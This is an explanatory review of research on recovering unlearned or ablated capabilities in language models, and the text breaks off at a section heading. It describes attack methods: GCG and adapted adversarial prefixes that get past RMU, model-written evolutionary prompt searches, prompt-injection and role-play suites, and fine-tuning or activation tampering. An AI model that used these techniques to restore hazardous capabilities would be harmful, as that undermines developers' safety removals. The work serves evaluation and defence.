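# Recovering isolated capabilities from a language model with adversarial prompts and in-context examples

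## What it means to isolate a capability, and how a prompt could bring it back

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and it generates text by repeating this step. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Some of what the model learns is dual-use. For example, some of the virology that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine could also help someone develop a pathogen. Developers would therefore like to build a model that lacks one capability but keeps the others.

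One way to remove a capability from a model is to isolate it during training. The developer modifies the training procedure to steer what the model learns from a chosen body of text into a designated part of the network, then deletes that part, a step known as ablation. The chosen text is called the forget set, and the text whose knowledge the model should keep is called the retain set. It is uncertain whether a user can recover the capability through the prompt alone, either with a specially chosen input or by including examples and facts.

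In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 26 million weights on Simple Stories, a synthetic collection of two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Four of the topics, including "A Deadline or Time Limit", each got a removable part of the network. Suppose the developer wants a model that has forgotten deadline stories but still writes well about everything else.

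### Weights and prompts

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Research on factual recall locates much of a model's knowledge in the MLPs. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a stored fact as a mapping from a key to a value. In an example from Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), a set of facts about capitals maps the key "France" to the value "Paris". The MLP stores this fact if its output for "France" has a larger inner product with the vector for "Paris" than with the vector for any other candidate, which makes "Paris" the most probable answer.

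Many facts share the same weights. In the analysis by Garcia and colleagues, the margin by which the right answer outscores the alternatives is a signal from the fact itself plus cross-talk from all the other facts. Older accounts that gave each fact its own neuron predict a lower storage capacity than real models have. This sharing of weights is a large part of why nobody can simply find the deadline stories in an ordinary model and delete them.

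A prompt is the text a model receives when it is used. It changes the model's activations, the temporary values that the network computes on the way to a prediction, but leaves the weights as they are. Even so, a prompt can change what a model is able to do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularised the name in-context learning for the way a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt. The paper compared prompts with no solved example (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and typically 10 to 100 examples (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that GPT-3 had to answer without a passage to consult, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no example to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Solved examples do not normally contain the answer to the next question, so the gain presumably came from knowledge already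 in the weights that the question alone had failed to bring out.

Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns something new from such a prompt or only recognises something it met in training. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) distinguishes retrieval, in which the prompt picks out a task from the training data, from learning proper, in which the model handles a task that was not in that data. If five sample stories make the deadline model fluent again, they may have reached something that the removal missed, or they may have taught a new theme to a model that could already write stories.

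There is also a mathematical account of what the prompt does to an MLP. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a simplified transformer block whose MLP begins with a weight matrix W. Let *a* be the output of the attention layer without some piece of context, and let *δ* be the change in that output when the context is present. Running the block with the context then gives exactly the same result as running it without the context and with W replaced by W + ΔW, where

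ΔW = (W*δ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

This update is an equivalence between two calculations, and no computer carries it out. W is a factor in the update, so if ablation has set a row of W to zero, the same row of ΔW is zero for every context. The surviving rows do change with the context, so a prompt can still act through them.

### Three ways to make a model lack a capability

In post-hoc unlearning, the developer trains a model on all 48 topics and then applies further updates that make it worse at deadline stories. This takes little compute, but the updates have to work on weights that the topic shares with everything else. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that such methods often damage related knowledge and have proved easy to reverse. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) also found unlearning easy to reverse,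 in an experiment close to the running example, where the forget set was children's stories that mention forests or trees. With the whole forget set labelled, a standard unlearning method that corrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted text produced the worst predictions on forest stories of any method tested, but retraining on 64 such stories undid most of the effect. The paper therefore distinguishes between a model that lacks the internal mechanism for a task and one that merely performs badly at it.

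Data filtering removes the deadline stories before training starts. If the filter catches them all, the model never sees them and an attacker has nothing from them to recover. But as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains, filtering yields one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who wants a version with virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for the public has to train two models.

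Isolation followed by ablation is meant to produce models with and without a capability from one training run. The model trains on every topic, a routing rule sends most of what it learns from deadline stories into one module, and the developer removes that module from the copies that should not have the capability. Whether this works as well as filtering has to be tested, so researchers who work on isolation also train a filtered reference model, which is a comparable model trained without the forget set (here, the deadline stories). Its performance shows what to expect from a model that the forget set has not influenced.

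A model can perform surprisingly well on a topic it never trained on. The filtered model of Roland and colleagues had never seen a deadline story, yet it predicted such stories as well as the full model did after 65% of its training. Their isolated and ablated model matched the full model at 61% of its training. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a deadline story, such as how characters, sentences and endings work, from the 44 other topics. A fair test of removal therefore cannot require the model to fail at the topic altogether.

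### What a prompt can reach after deletion

The design used by Roland and colleagues makes the central point about mechanism easy to see. Each of their layers adds up the outputs of its modules:

h_out = Σ *mᵢ* Eᵢ(h_in)

Here Eᵢ is the i-th module, h_in is the input to the layer, and mᵢ is a switch that is either 1 or 0. A prompt can influence only h_in on the right-hand side. If the developer has deleted the deadline module, its term is missing from the sum for every h_in, so no prompt can switch the module back on.

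A module that is switched off but still present is the exception, because its weights remain in the model file and setting *mᵢ* back to 1 fully restores the capability. A prompt cannot do that in this design, because the operator sets the switch and the network has no learned router that chooses modules based on the text. Ghosal and colleagues offer a similar choice in their system, where a developer can withhold the neurons of a given source at inference or zero them permanently. Anyone who obtains the files of a model with a switched-off module can turn the module on. If surrounding software selected modules based on the content of a request, a user might also be able to trick it into turning the module on. A test that claims to measure deletion has to rule out the possibility that the module was simply switched back on.

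After certain weights are deleted, the model may still write a good deadline story when someone prompts it well, so the deletion alone does not determine how the model behaves. If the model does write one, the ability must come from one of four sources.

The most obvious way a prompt could bring back a capability is through residual knowledge, meaning knowledge of the forget set that is still in the remaining weights. Isolation is seldom complete. In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues deliberately let training on the four removable topics update the shared weights with a probability of 0.3, because stricter separation has drawbacks. Some of what the model learned about deadlines could well be stored outside the module. Mislabelled stories have the same effect, because a deadline story filed under another topic trains the shared weights directly.

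Suppressed knowledge differs in that the capability is largely intact and the model is only prevented from showing it. Post-hoc unlearning typically has this weakness. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. They instructed a chat model not to give famous quotes, and it declined to give them. An optimized string of a few tokens still made it produce a quote, and the string was about as short as the one needed without the instruction. This is unsurprising because the instruction did not change the weights, but a tester who only asked for the quote directly would have recorded that the model did not have it.

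A model may be able to derive a removed capability from what it still knows, even if no trace of the forget set remains. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model will still have "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for permitted subjects. A prompt can then combine them into "tiger" again in one sentence. The deadline model likewise still has clocks, hurry and disappointment from its other stories. Ghosal and colleagues found the effect in trained models. A model retrained without a given Wikipedia article could still predict some facts that occurred only in that article, apparently because it could infer them from related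 articles.

Lastly, the prompt may supply the information. If a user pastes in three deadline stories and asks for a fourth, the model can work from the pasted text. Shumailov and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for cases where in-context learning brings in knowledge that a model has lost or never had, and they argue that even a perfect removal method is vulnerable to it. They conclude that a developer who wants to prevent a use, rather than just remove some data, will also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs. This seems right for information that is easy to obtain and short enough to paste. It is less clear for a skill that takes thousands of documents to acquire, where the outcome depends on how much the model can learn from a prompt.

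It can also be hard to tell when a prompt supplies the answer itself. An optimized string looks like gibberish, but it may encode the answer, because the search that produced it was aimed at a known answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that optimized prompts can force a model to output anything, including text it never saw, so they looked at how short the prompt could be. If a two-token prompt produces a whole sentence, most of that sentence must come from the weights. They never found a prompt shorter than the text it produced for 100 random token sequences, or for news sentences published after the models' training. For famous quotes, they found a shorter prompt in almost half of the cases with one model of 1.4 billion weights.

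Comparing the ablated model with the filtered reference model helps show where a recovered capability came from. The filtered model has no knowledge of the forget set, whether residual or suppressed, but it can derive answers from general knowledge and use a passage pasted into the prompt as well as any comparable model. If the same prompt brings both models to the same level, derivation or information in the prompt is enough to explain the result. If the ablated model gains clearly more, some knowledge of the forget set probably survived in its weights. This inference depends on how well the filter worked and how closely the two models match.

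### Kinds of attack and the access they need

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean any attempt to get the best performance a model is capable of on a task. The methods differ in what they require of the attacker, so an ordinary user could try only some of them.

| Attack | Access it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten question | Sending text to the model | The wording of the request |
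| Few-shot prompt | Sending text, plus some solved examples | The context before the question |
| Supplied passage | Sending text, plus a source that contains the answer | The information in the context |
| GCG | Gradients, and so normally the weights | A string of tokens added to the prompt |
| Perturbed activations | Control over the running network | Values inside the model during use |
| Fine-tuning attack | The weights or a fine-tuning service, plus training data | The weights themselves |

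The simplest probes are rewritten questions. Those in *CAP* (2026), a paper on unlearning through prompts, include synonyms, role play, multiple-choice versions and questions that run in reverse, from the answer to the subject. For the deadline model, a tester might avoid the word "deadline" and ask for a story in which the bakery closes at noon. These probes mainly detect suppression that depends on particular wordings. A few-shot prompt first shows the model several finished deadline stories, which can help it retrieve the capability or learn it from the examples. A prompt can also supply a passage containing the answer, which the model has to find and use. Success then shows that the model can read about the subject, which is a legitimate safety concern but provides little evidence of what the weights contain.

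An adversarial prompt is an input that somebody has chosen or optimized to make a model produce what it normally would not. The best-known automatic method for finding one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed to break the refusals of chatbots. The attacker fixes a target output and looks for tokens that make it as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

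L(prompt) = −log p(target | prompt).

Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot adjust them gradually, and trying every replacement would take too long. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens are likely to reduce the loss at each position in the adversarial string. It tests a random batch of these candidates by computing their true loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chooses a single position before it tries replacements. In one comparison, GCG made a model reproduce the exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

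GCG needs a model's weights to search for a string, but the string is plain text that can be used on other models, so GCG still counts as a prompt attack. Zou and colleagues optimized strings on openly available models and found that many also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not access. They optimized for the opening of a compliant reply, assuming the model would continue from there. A recovery test can optimize for the forgotten text itself, but then the string may contain the answer. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by optimizing one string to work across many questions, which leaves little room in it for the answer to any single question.

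The last two rows of the table are examples of what Che and colleagues call model tampering, not prompt attacks. One form of tampering perturbs activations, changing values inside the network while it runs to ones that might be impossible to produce with any typed prompt. A related form optimizes the numerical vectors that stand for input tokens, without requiring them to correspond to real tokens. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of such stress tests, classes this method as an attack at inference that leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning, a third form, goes further and trains the model again.

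They run tampering attacks alongside prompt attacks for two reasons. First, some attackers can tamper with the model because the developer has published the weights, sells fine-tuning as a service or has had the weights stolen. Second, prompt testing is never complete. There are more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the worst result testers find is only a lower bound on what is possible. In their experiments with unlearned models, fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompt attack, so it gave a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. The gap could be very wide. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 0.25, the model with their best overall unlearning score rose from 0.26 to 0.28 under the strongest prompt attack and to 0.66 under the strongest tampering attack. The original model scored 0.70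 before unlearning.

Those models had all gone through post-hoc unlearning and probably still contained the knowledge. For an ablated model, the same estimate may be much too pessimistic, since fine-tuning on deadline stories can also teach the model the topic from scratch. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough data and computing power could partly restore the capability even in a model that was never trained on the forget set. So they fine-tuned every model in a comparison, including the filtered ones, on the same small sample.

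## Adversarial prompts against models unlearned after training

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 used prompts to test how much knowledge post-hoc unlearning had suppressed rather than removed. Each recovered material that the models no longer gave in answer to plain questions. Their main results range from a gain of about 15 points to a success rate of 93%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers defined success.

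### How RMU and NPO suppress knowledge

Two unlearning methods recur in these studies. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who introduced it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. RMU acts on the model's activations. The developer picks a layer and trains the weights in a narrow window of MLP layers with two aims. On forget text, the activations at that layer should move to a fixed random vector. On retain text, they should stay where the original model had them. In simplified form, training minimises

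L = ‖h_new(forget text) − c*u*‖² + α‖h_new(retain text) − h_old(retain text)‖²,

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, *u* is a random direction, c sets its size and α balances the two aims. On forget text the later layers then receive noise, and the model typically produces gibberish.

Neither term depends on the answer to a hazardous question. The model can satisfy both by detecting forget text and disrupting its own activations in response, with most of its weights unchanged. It should therefore process an input that escapes detection much as it did before unlearning. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for a more selective method because of a related weakness in RMU, which perturbs activations without regard to which features in them carry the unwanted knowledge.

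Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, acts on answers. Its predecessor, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse by raising the prediction loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so the model soon falls apart and writes incoherent text. NPO instead compares the current model with the original. If r is the probability that the current model gives to a forget answer, divided by the probability that the original gave it, NPO minimises

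L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

averaged over the forget set, where β is a constant that the developer chooses. The strength of the push against an answer is the derivative of this loss with respect to the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the push is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push drops to about 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth.

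This fading keeps the model from collapsing, but it also means that training nearly stops once the listed answers have become improbable after the listed questions. The model can reach that point by learning to give different answers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the gradient-based methods and concluded that gradient ascent starts a new path instead of reversing the original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. The review found no method that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

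### Strings found with gradients

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that early tests with GCG overstated RMU's resistance to optimized prompts. Standard GCG works poorly with the noise that RMU adds to the activations, so a failed search is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

The researchers adapted the attack to RMU, which starts adding noise once the model recognises hazardous text. They placed the adversarial string before the question to prevent this recognition, and gave more weight to the loss on early tokens. They optimised the string on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model did not, then measured accuracy on the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions. They counted the most probable option as the model's answer to each question, so that refusals would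 not mask retained knowledge.

The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% on these questions, where guessing would score 25%. RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, and the adversarial prefix raised it to 53.9%, recovering about 70% of the loss. For NPO, the prefix raised the score from 29.5% to 46.0%, recovering a little under half of the loss. For comparison, a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training, to refuse hazardous questions went from 27.9% to 49.0%. By this measure, RMU gave less protection against an adapted prompt than refusal training did, and NPO gave a little more.

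Like Che and colleagues' strings, the prefix had to work across many questions, so the recovered accuracy must come from the weights. In another experiment, Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the directions in which they differed, and removed those directions from the unlearned model while it ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original. This is model tampering rather than a prompt attack, but it shows that practically all the tested knowledge was still in the model. Fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples had much the same effect.

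The researchers also tried to read answers directly from the activations of intermediate layers, using a technique known as the logit lens. For the RMU model, this gave an accuracy of 31.8% at best, close to chance. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though a suitable prefix could bring the model's accuracy back to 53.9%.

The attack only partly reflects real misuse. Łucki and colleagues assumed access to the weights and to the original model. Their best prefixes raised the multiple-choice score but did not necessarily restore a usable chatbot. When a prefix did restore conversation, the answers to hazardous questions were often wrong and overconfident. A higher multiple-choice score is good evidence that the model still stores the knowledge, but weaker evidence that a user could get reliable instructions from it.

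In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined how much access such an attack needs. They used NPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget well-known people, such as the novelist Stephen King. Their Dynamic Unlearning Attack optimizes a suffix, as GCG does, to work across several questions at once. They took the questions from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge, and averaged their results over ten models, each with a different person to forget.

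The attacker optimized the suffix on either the unlearned model or the original model, which anyone can download if its weights are public. The experiments also varied whether the attacker knew the test questions, only which person the model was supposed to have forgotten, or neither. An attacker who knew neither optimized the suffix using questions about other people.

The largest gain over plain questions was 15.25%, for an attacker who had both the unlearned model and the test questions. The gains shrank as the attacker knew less about the target, but the suffixes still did better than manipulative questions GPT-4 wrote for comparison. Suffixes optimized on the original model were almost as effective as those optimized on the unlearned model, and were sometimes better when the attacker knew the person but not the questions.

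That transfer is the most informative finding, because a suffix optimized only on the original model cannot exploit a quirk that unlearning introduced. If the suffix still draws an answer from the unlearned model, the two models probably retrieve the fact in much the same way. Transfer also weakens a defence based on secrecy, since a company that has published the original model but keeps the unlearned weights private has already given the attacker most of what the search requires.

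Yuan and colleagues also state that they recovered knowledge in 55.2% of the questions without access to the unlearned model's parameters. Their measure was ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's wording that appears in the reply in the same order. In their main comparison of methods, NPO had lowered this only from 70.3 to 39.0 on plain questions. The models evidently still revealed much of the material without adversarial suffixes, so the suffixes cannot account for all of the 55.2%.

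### Prompts written by another model

More recent attacks use no gradients and have a language model write the prompts. These read like ordinary requests, and the attacker only needs to send text and see the replies. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an evolutionary search. A "hacker" model writes 1,500 variants of a plain question, and the unlearned model answers each one. A judge model compares each reply with the correct answer and scores it from 0 to 1. The 20 best prompts go back to the hacker, which writes 80 variants of each, and the search narrows over at most five rounds. The hacker is instructed to abandon prompts with low scores and polish those with high scores. The search uses at most 4,220 prompts per question and stops at the first success.

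Most of the tests used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then make it unlearn some of them. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. Rybak and colleagues attacked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that was supposed to have unlearned 20 of the authors. They also attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 biology questions from WMDP.

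The attack success rate (ASR) here is the percentage of questions for which the search found at least one successful prompt. The table compares the search with asking the plain question once and with sampling 1,000 replies without refining the prompt. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model. AltPO also rewards plausible false answers, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

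| Method | TOFU: plain question | TOFU: 1,000 replies | TOFU: evolved prompts | WMDP: plain question | WMDP: 1,000 replies | WMDP: evolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| AltPO | 1.50% | 13.25% | 30.00% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
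| GradDiff | 0.00% | 1.75% | 8.25% | 21% | 24% | 31% |

The 93% at the top of the range was for a model trained to answer "I don't know" to the WMDP questions.

Repeated sampling can recover some forgotten answers without a clever prompt. With SimNPO on TOFU, it reached a recovery rate of 45.25%, so the forgotten answer was often still available but less likely than another reply, and it appeared after enough samples. With RMU, a thousand samples almost never produced the answer, but rewriting the question raised the rate more than ninefold.

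Which method resists adversarial prompts better also depends on the material. NPO leaked less than SimNPO on the invented authors but much more on biology. The two methods had similar scores on the usual measures of forgetting for both materials, so a developer could not have predicted from those scores which model would leak more.

In August 2026 Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, applied a similar loop to four methods on equal terms. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all the TOFU authors, then made copies forget two of them with NPO, SimNPO, RMU or AltPO. That left 40 questions. A separate Llama model wrote and revised the attacks, which came in eight suites that fall into four categories:

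- Role-playing, with one suite that assigns the model a persona.
- Prompt injection, with one suite that claims authority and one that imitates system instructions.
- Rephrasing, with direct, hypothetical, multiple-choice and step-by-step versions of the question.
- Knowledge routing, with one suite that starts a passage for the model to complete.

The average attack success rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU. The model without unlearning reached 87.5%. Prompt injection worked best, at about 87% on average, and multiple-choice questions worked worst, at 45% to 70%. Completion prompts reached 95% against RMU but only 72.5% to 77.5% against the others. A tester who used only one type of prompt could have reached quite different conclusions about the same model, depending on the type.

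These results look much worse for unlearning than SimNPO's score of 0.999 out of 1 on Forget Quality, the standard measure, which tests how closely a model's behaviour on the forget questions resembles that of a reference model trained without the forgotten authors. But the two evaluations differ in both their prompts and their scoring method. Forget Quality is a statistical test on the probabilities that a model assigns to right and wrong answers, while the attack success rate comes from a judge that reads the replies. Gupta and colleagues do not report how the same judge would score replies to the original, unaltered questions. The closest substitute is the direct suite, which does little more than ask for the fact and already had a success rate of 77.5% to 82.5%. A good part of the contrast may therefore come from the judge rather than the attacks.

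They also translated the questions into seven other languages, without adversarial wording, and measured leaks by word overlap with the reference answer. Only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which could partly be an artefact, since word overlap can miss a correct reply written in another language or script.

### What counts as a successful attack

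REBEL's plain questions recovered a forgotten answer from the RMU model in 0.25% of cases, while the direct suite of Gupta and colleagues did so in 82.5%. The studies used different models and forget sets, and the later one revised its failed prompts, but the gap also reflects very different definitions of success.

| Study | Score for a single reply | What counts as success | What the percentage measures |
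|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Whether the correct option has the highest probability | A substantial rise in accuracy | Questions answered correctly with a shared prefix |
| Yuan and colleagues | Overlap with the correct wording | No cut-off | Average overlap |
| Rybak and colleagues | A judge's verdict, or the most probable option on WMDP | The full name, exact word or a very close paraphrase | Questions for which any prompt in the search succeeded |
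| Gupta and colleagues | A judge's leakage score from 0 to 1 | A score above 0.2 | Replies, averaged over eight suites |

Rybak and colleagues instructed their judge to reject near misses, such as a reply with the right surname but the wrong first name. They also did not count replies that scored around 0.8, which contained traces of the answer but were ambiguous. The later study, by Gupta and colleagues, counted any reply that scored above 0.2. It used a different model as its judge, so the two scales are not interchangeable, but it was clearly more lenient.

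The threshold matters most where many scores lie close to it. Gupta and colleagues published ten replies, chosen to cover all the methods and suites, with the judge's score and the verdict of a human annotator who did not see that score. Four of the ten scored between 0.189 and 0.214. The annotator found that two of these four revealed at least part of the answer and two did not. At the chosen threshold of 0.2, seven of the ten replies count as leaks. The count would be nine at a threshold of 0.18, five at 0.3, four at 0.5 and one at 0.8.

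These ten replies are not a random sample, so they are no basis for recalculating the averages of 72.8% to 84.3%. They do show that a stricter threshold could lower those averages a great deal without necessarily making them more accurate. The judge and the annotator agreed on seven of the ten replies at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, but on only six at 0.5. One invented answer, which gave an author's parents the wrong professions in a sentence built like the correct one, scored 0.739, higher than five of the six replies that the annotator marked as real leaks. No threshold could therefore have separated the real leaks from the other replies.

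Gupta and colleagues also give no baseline attack success rate from a reference model trained without the data to be forgotten. TOFU provides for such a model because its Forget Quality metric depends on it. If lucky guesses and the judge's mistakes produced a 10% rate on that model, the unlearned models would have kept most of what they were supposed to lose, whereas a 60% rate would mean that much of the apparent leakage was noise.

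### Whether the prompt supplied the answer

Rybak and colleagues argue that if a model had truly forgotten something, no prompt could reliably recover it. That holds only if the prompt does not supply the information, and their hacker model has access to the correct answer. In the open-ended tests, its instructions include the answer as context but forbid it to put any direct part of the answer into the prompt, a rule that a language model does not always follow.

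A published trace shows it failing. The question was where an invented author grew up and how this might have influenced her writing, and the correct answer named Karachi. The prompts in both later rounds mention her childhood in Karachi, and the search recorded a success when the reply described the city's landscape. Because the prompts had already named the city, this success alone proves nothing about the model's memory. But the model had also named Karachi in its reply to the original question, before any attack, and the judge had scored that reply at 0.20 and not counted it. The model therefore did know the fact, and the search attributed the answer to the wrong prompt.

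Prompts can also hint at the answer without stating it. One original question asked only for an author's genre, and the hidden answer was that he wrote Star Wars stories. A successful prompt instead asked which "universe" his work belonged to. Many models would guess Star Wars from that wording.

The risk is greater in the WMDP tests, where the hacker sees the correct option and the probability the model gives to each alternative. Depending on these scores, the hacker is instructed to argue against the strongest wrong option or to add keywords unique to the correct one, and its instructions omit the rule against including the answer. One published example replaces the original question with one about a different biological effect, so picking the right letter doesn't show that the model can answer the original.

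The search also gets thousands of attempts at each four-option question and stops as soon as the model ranks the correct option first. A model with no relevant knowledge would sometimes do this because its preferences shift with the wording. Chance is therefore 25% for a plain question but unknown, and probably higher, for the full search. Success is still far from automatic, since the models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO stayed near 30%. They may have lost more of the knowledge. Alternatively, their preference for one letter may be harder to shift, and in both published SimNPO examples the model initially put more than 80% of its probability on option B.

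The replies published by Gupta and colleagues give firmer evidence, at least in some cases. None of the ten prompts includes the answer. In one case the NPO model reproduced word for word a sentence about how the professions of an invented writer's parents had shaped his style. The model could not have guessed that sentence, so it must have come from the weights. Their showcase example is weaker evidence. The SimNPO model correctly stated that an author was born in Kuwait City, but the author's surname is Al-Kuwaiti, so a model that had never read the biography might well give the same answer.

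The studies establish that knowledge survives in these models. The best evidence is the prefix that worked across a thousand questions, the suffixes that transferred between subjects, and the long invented details that the models reproduced verbatim. The model-written attacks are a less clear measure of how much survives, and the 93% in particular could include much that the prompts supplied.

### Replies from more resistant methods

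Developers of unlearning methods have responded by trying to make unlearned models resist such attacks. Yuan and colleagues followed their own attack with AdvNPO, which perturbs the model's activations directly during training instead of searching for adversarial prompts to train against. For each batch of questions whose answers the model should forget, an inner step finds a small vector that, when added to the activations at the fourth layer, makes those answers as likely as possible. An outer step then updates the weights to make the answers unlikely even with the vector added.

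This lowered the average overlap with the correct answers to the forget questions from 40.3 under ordinary NPO to 15.5. It also lowered the overlap on neighbouring questions, which the model should still answer, from 75.1 to 63.3. Before any unlearning, that overlap was 87.6.

They then optimized new suffixes against the finished AdvNPO models, as an informed attacker would. These suffixes still recovered some of the unlearned capability, but the same attack recovered nearly twice as much from ordinary NPO models. Suffixes optimized on the original model, which had transferred well before, had little effect on the AdvNPO models. AdvNPO is real progress against this type of attack, but these results don't show how it would fare against fluent prompts from a search like REBEL.

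A method from September 2026 reports some of the lowest leakage figures so far. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, change only a few layers of the model. For each layer ℓ they compute

Sig(ℓ) = ‖gradient of the forget loss‖ / (‖gradient of the retain loss‖ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value marks a layer where an update affects the forget set strongly and the retain set weakly. They update the highest-scoring layers, leave the rest alone, and add another layer if the model has not forgotten enough.

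On a TOFU test with a one-billion-parameter Llama, adversarial prompts recovered the forgotten answer 11.6% of the time under the best method, compared with 16.5% under the next-best method and 28.4% under a version of NPO. A reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE overlap with the correct answer exceeded 0.30. This rule can count false answers as leaks. The false answer about the author's parents in the study by Gupta and colleagues would easily exceed the threshold, because it repeats most of the correct sentence and changes only the professions.

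The attacks were not adapted to the method. Ranjan and colleagues put the questions into four types of wrapper (role play, instructions to override earlier ones, extraction requests and jailbreak suffixes) and averaged the results. They applied the wrappers only at evaluation and do not describe any search that used the finished model's replies or gradients to improve them. The wrappers were also weak, raising the leakage rate by only 2.9 percentage points from 8.7% without any attack.

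The earlier studies show that a result of this kind guarantees little. RMU appeared to resist GCG until Łucki and colleagues adjusted the attack to RMU's noise. In REBEL's tests, repeated sampling succeeded against RMU in 1.75% of cases, but prompts refined with feedback succeeded in 16.5%. The layer-selective method may well be more robust than its competitors, since it did best against the same wrappers. But its 11.6% leakage was measured under only four fixed types of prompt, and Ranjan and colleagues claim no formal guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

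## Few-shot examples that restore suppressed abilities

An attacker without gradients or a second model to write prompts can still put a few solved questions before the target question, which is enough to restore suppressed abilities in some unlearned models. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, gave five solved biology questions to a Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology through NPO. Its score on other biology questions rose from 0.139 to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517 with the same prompt. The score of a model unlearned with SimNPO, a close relative of NPO, rose only from 0.084 to 0.148.

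A gain like this is hard to interpret, because a solved example can help a model in at least four ways. It can show the answer format, such as a single letter. It can prompt the model to attempt a task that training has taught it to refuse or answer badly. It can point the model to knowledge that it stores but does not use. Or it can teach the task itself, by giving the model enough information to work out a rule it never had. Teaching requires no stored knowledge of the task, and even without such knowledge, a better format can raise a score from near zero to the level of guessing.

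### Recognising a task and learning one

Research on ordinary in-context learning makes a simpler distinction, between retrieving a familiar task and learning a new one. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls these task recognition and task learning, and separates them by changing the labels in the examples. If film reviews are labelled "positive" or "negative" at random, the model can still recognise the task but cannot learn it from the examples. If meaningless symbols consistently replace those words, the model has little to recognise and must learn which symbol goes with which kind of review. The separation is imperfect because even "0" has a negative association from pre-training.

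*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the same pair of tests. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to different attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer.

Few-shot examples seem to help with multiple-choice questions mostly by letting the model recognize the task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones barely lowered performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible answers, the type of input text and the overall format mattered more. Five solved virology questions may therefore help mainly by making clear that the next item is also a virology question with a one-letter answer.

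### Password-locked models

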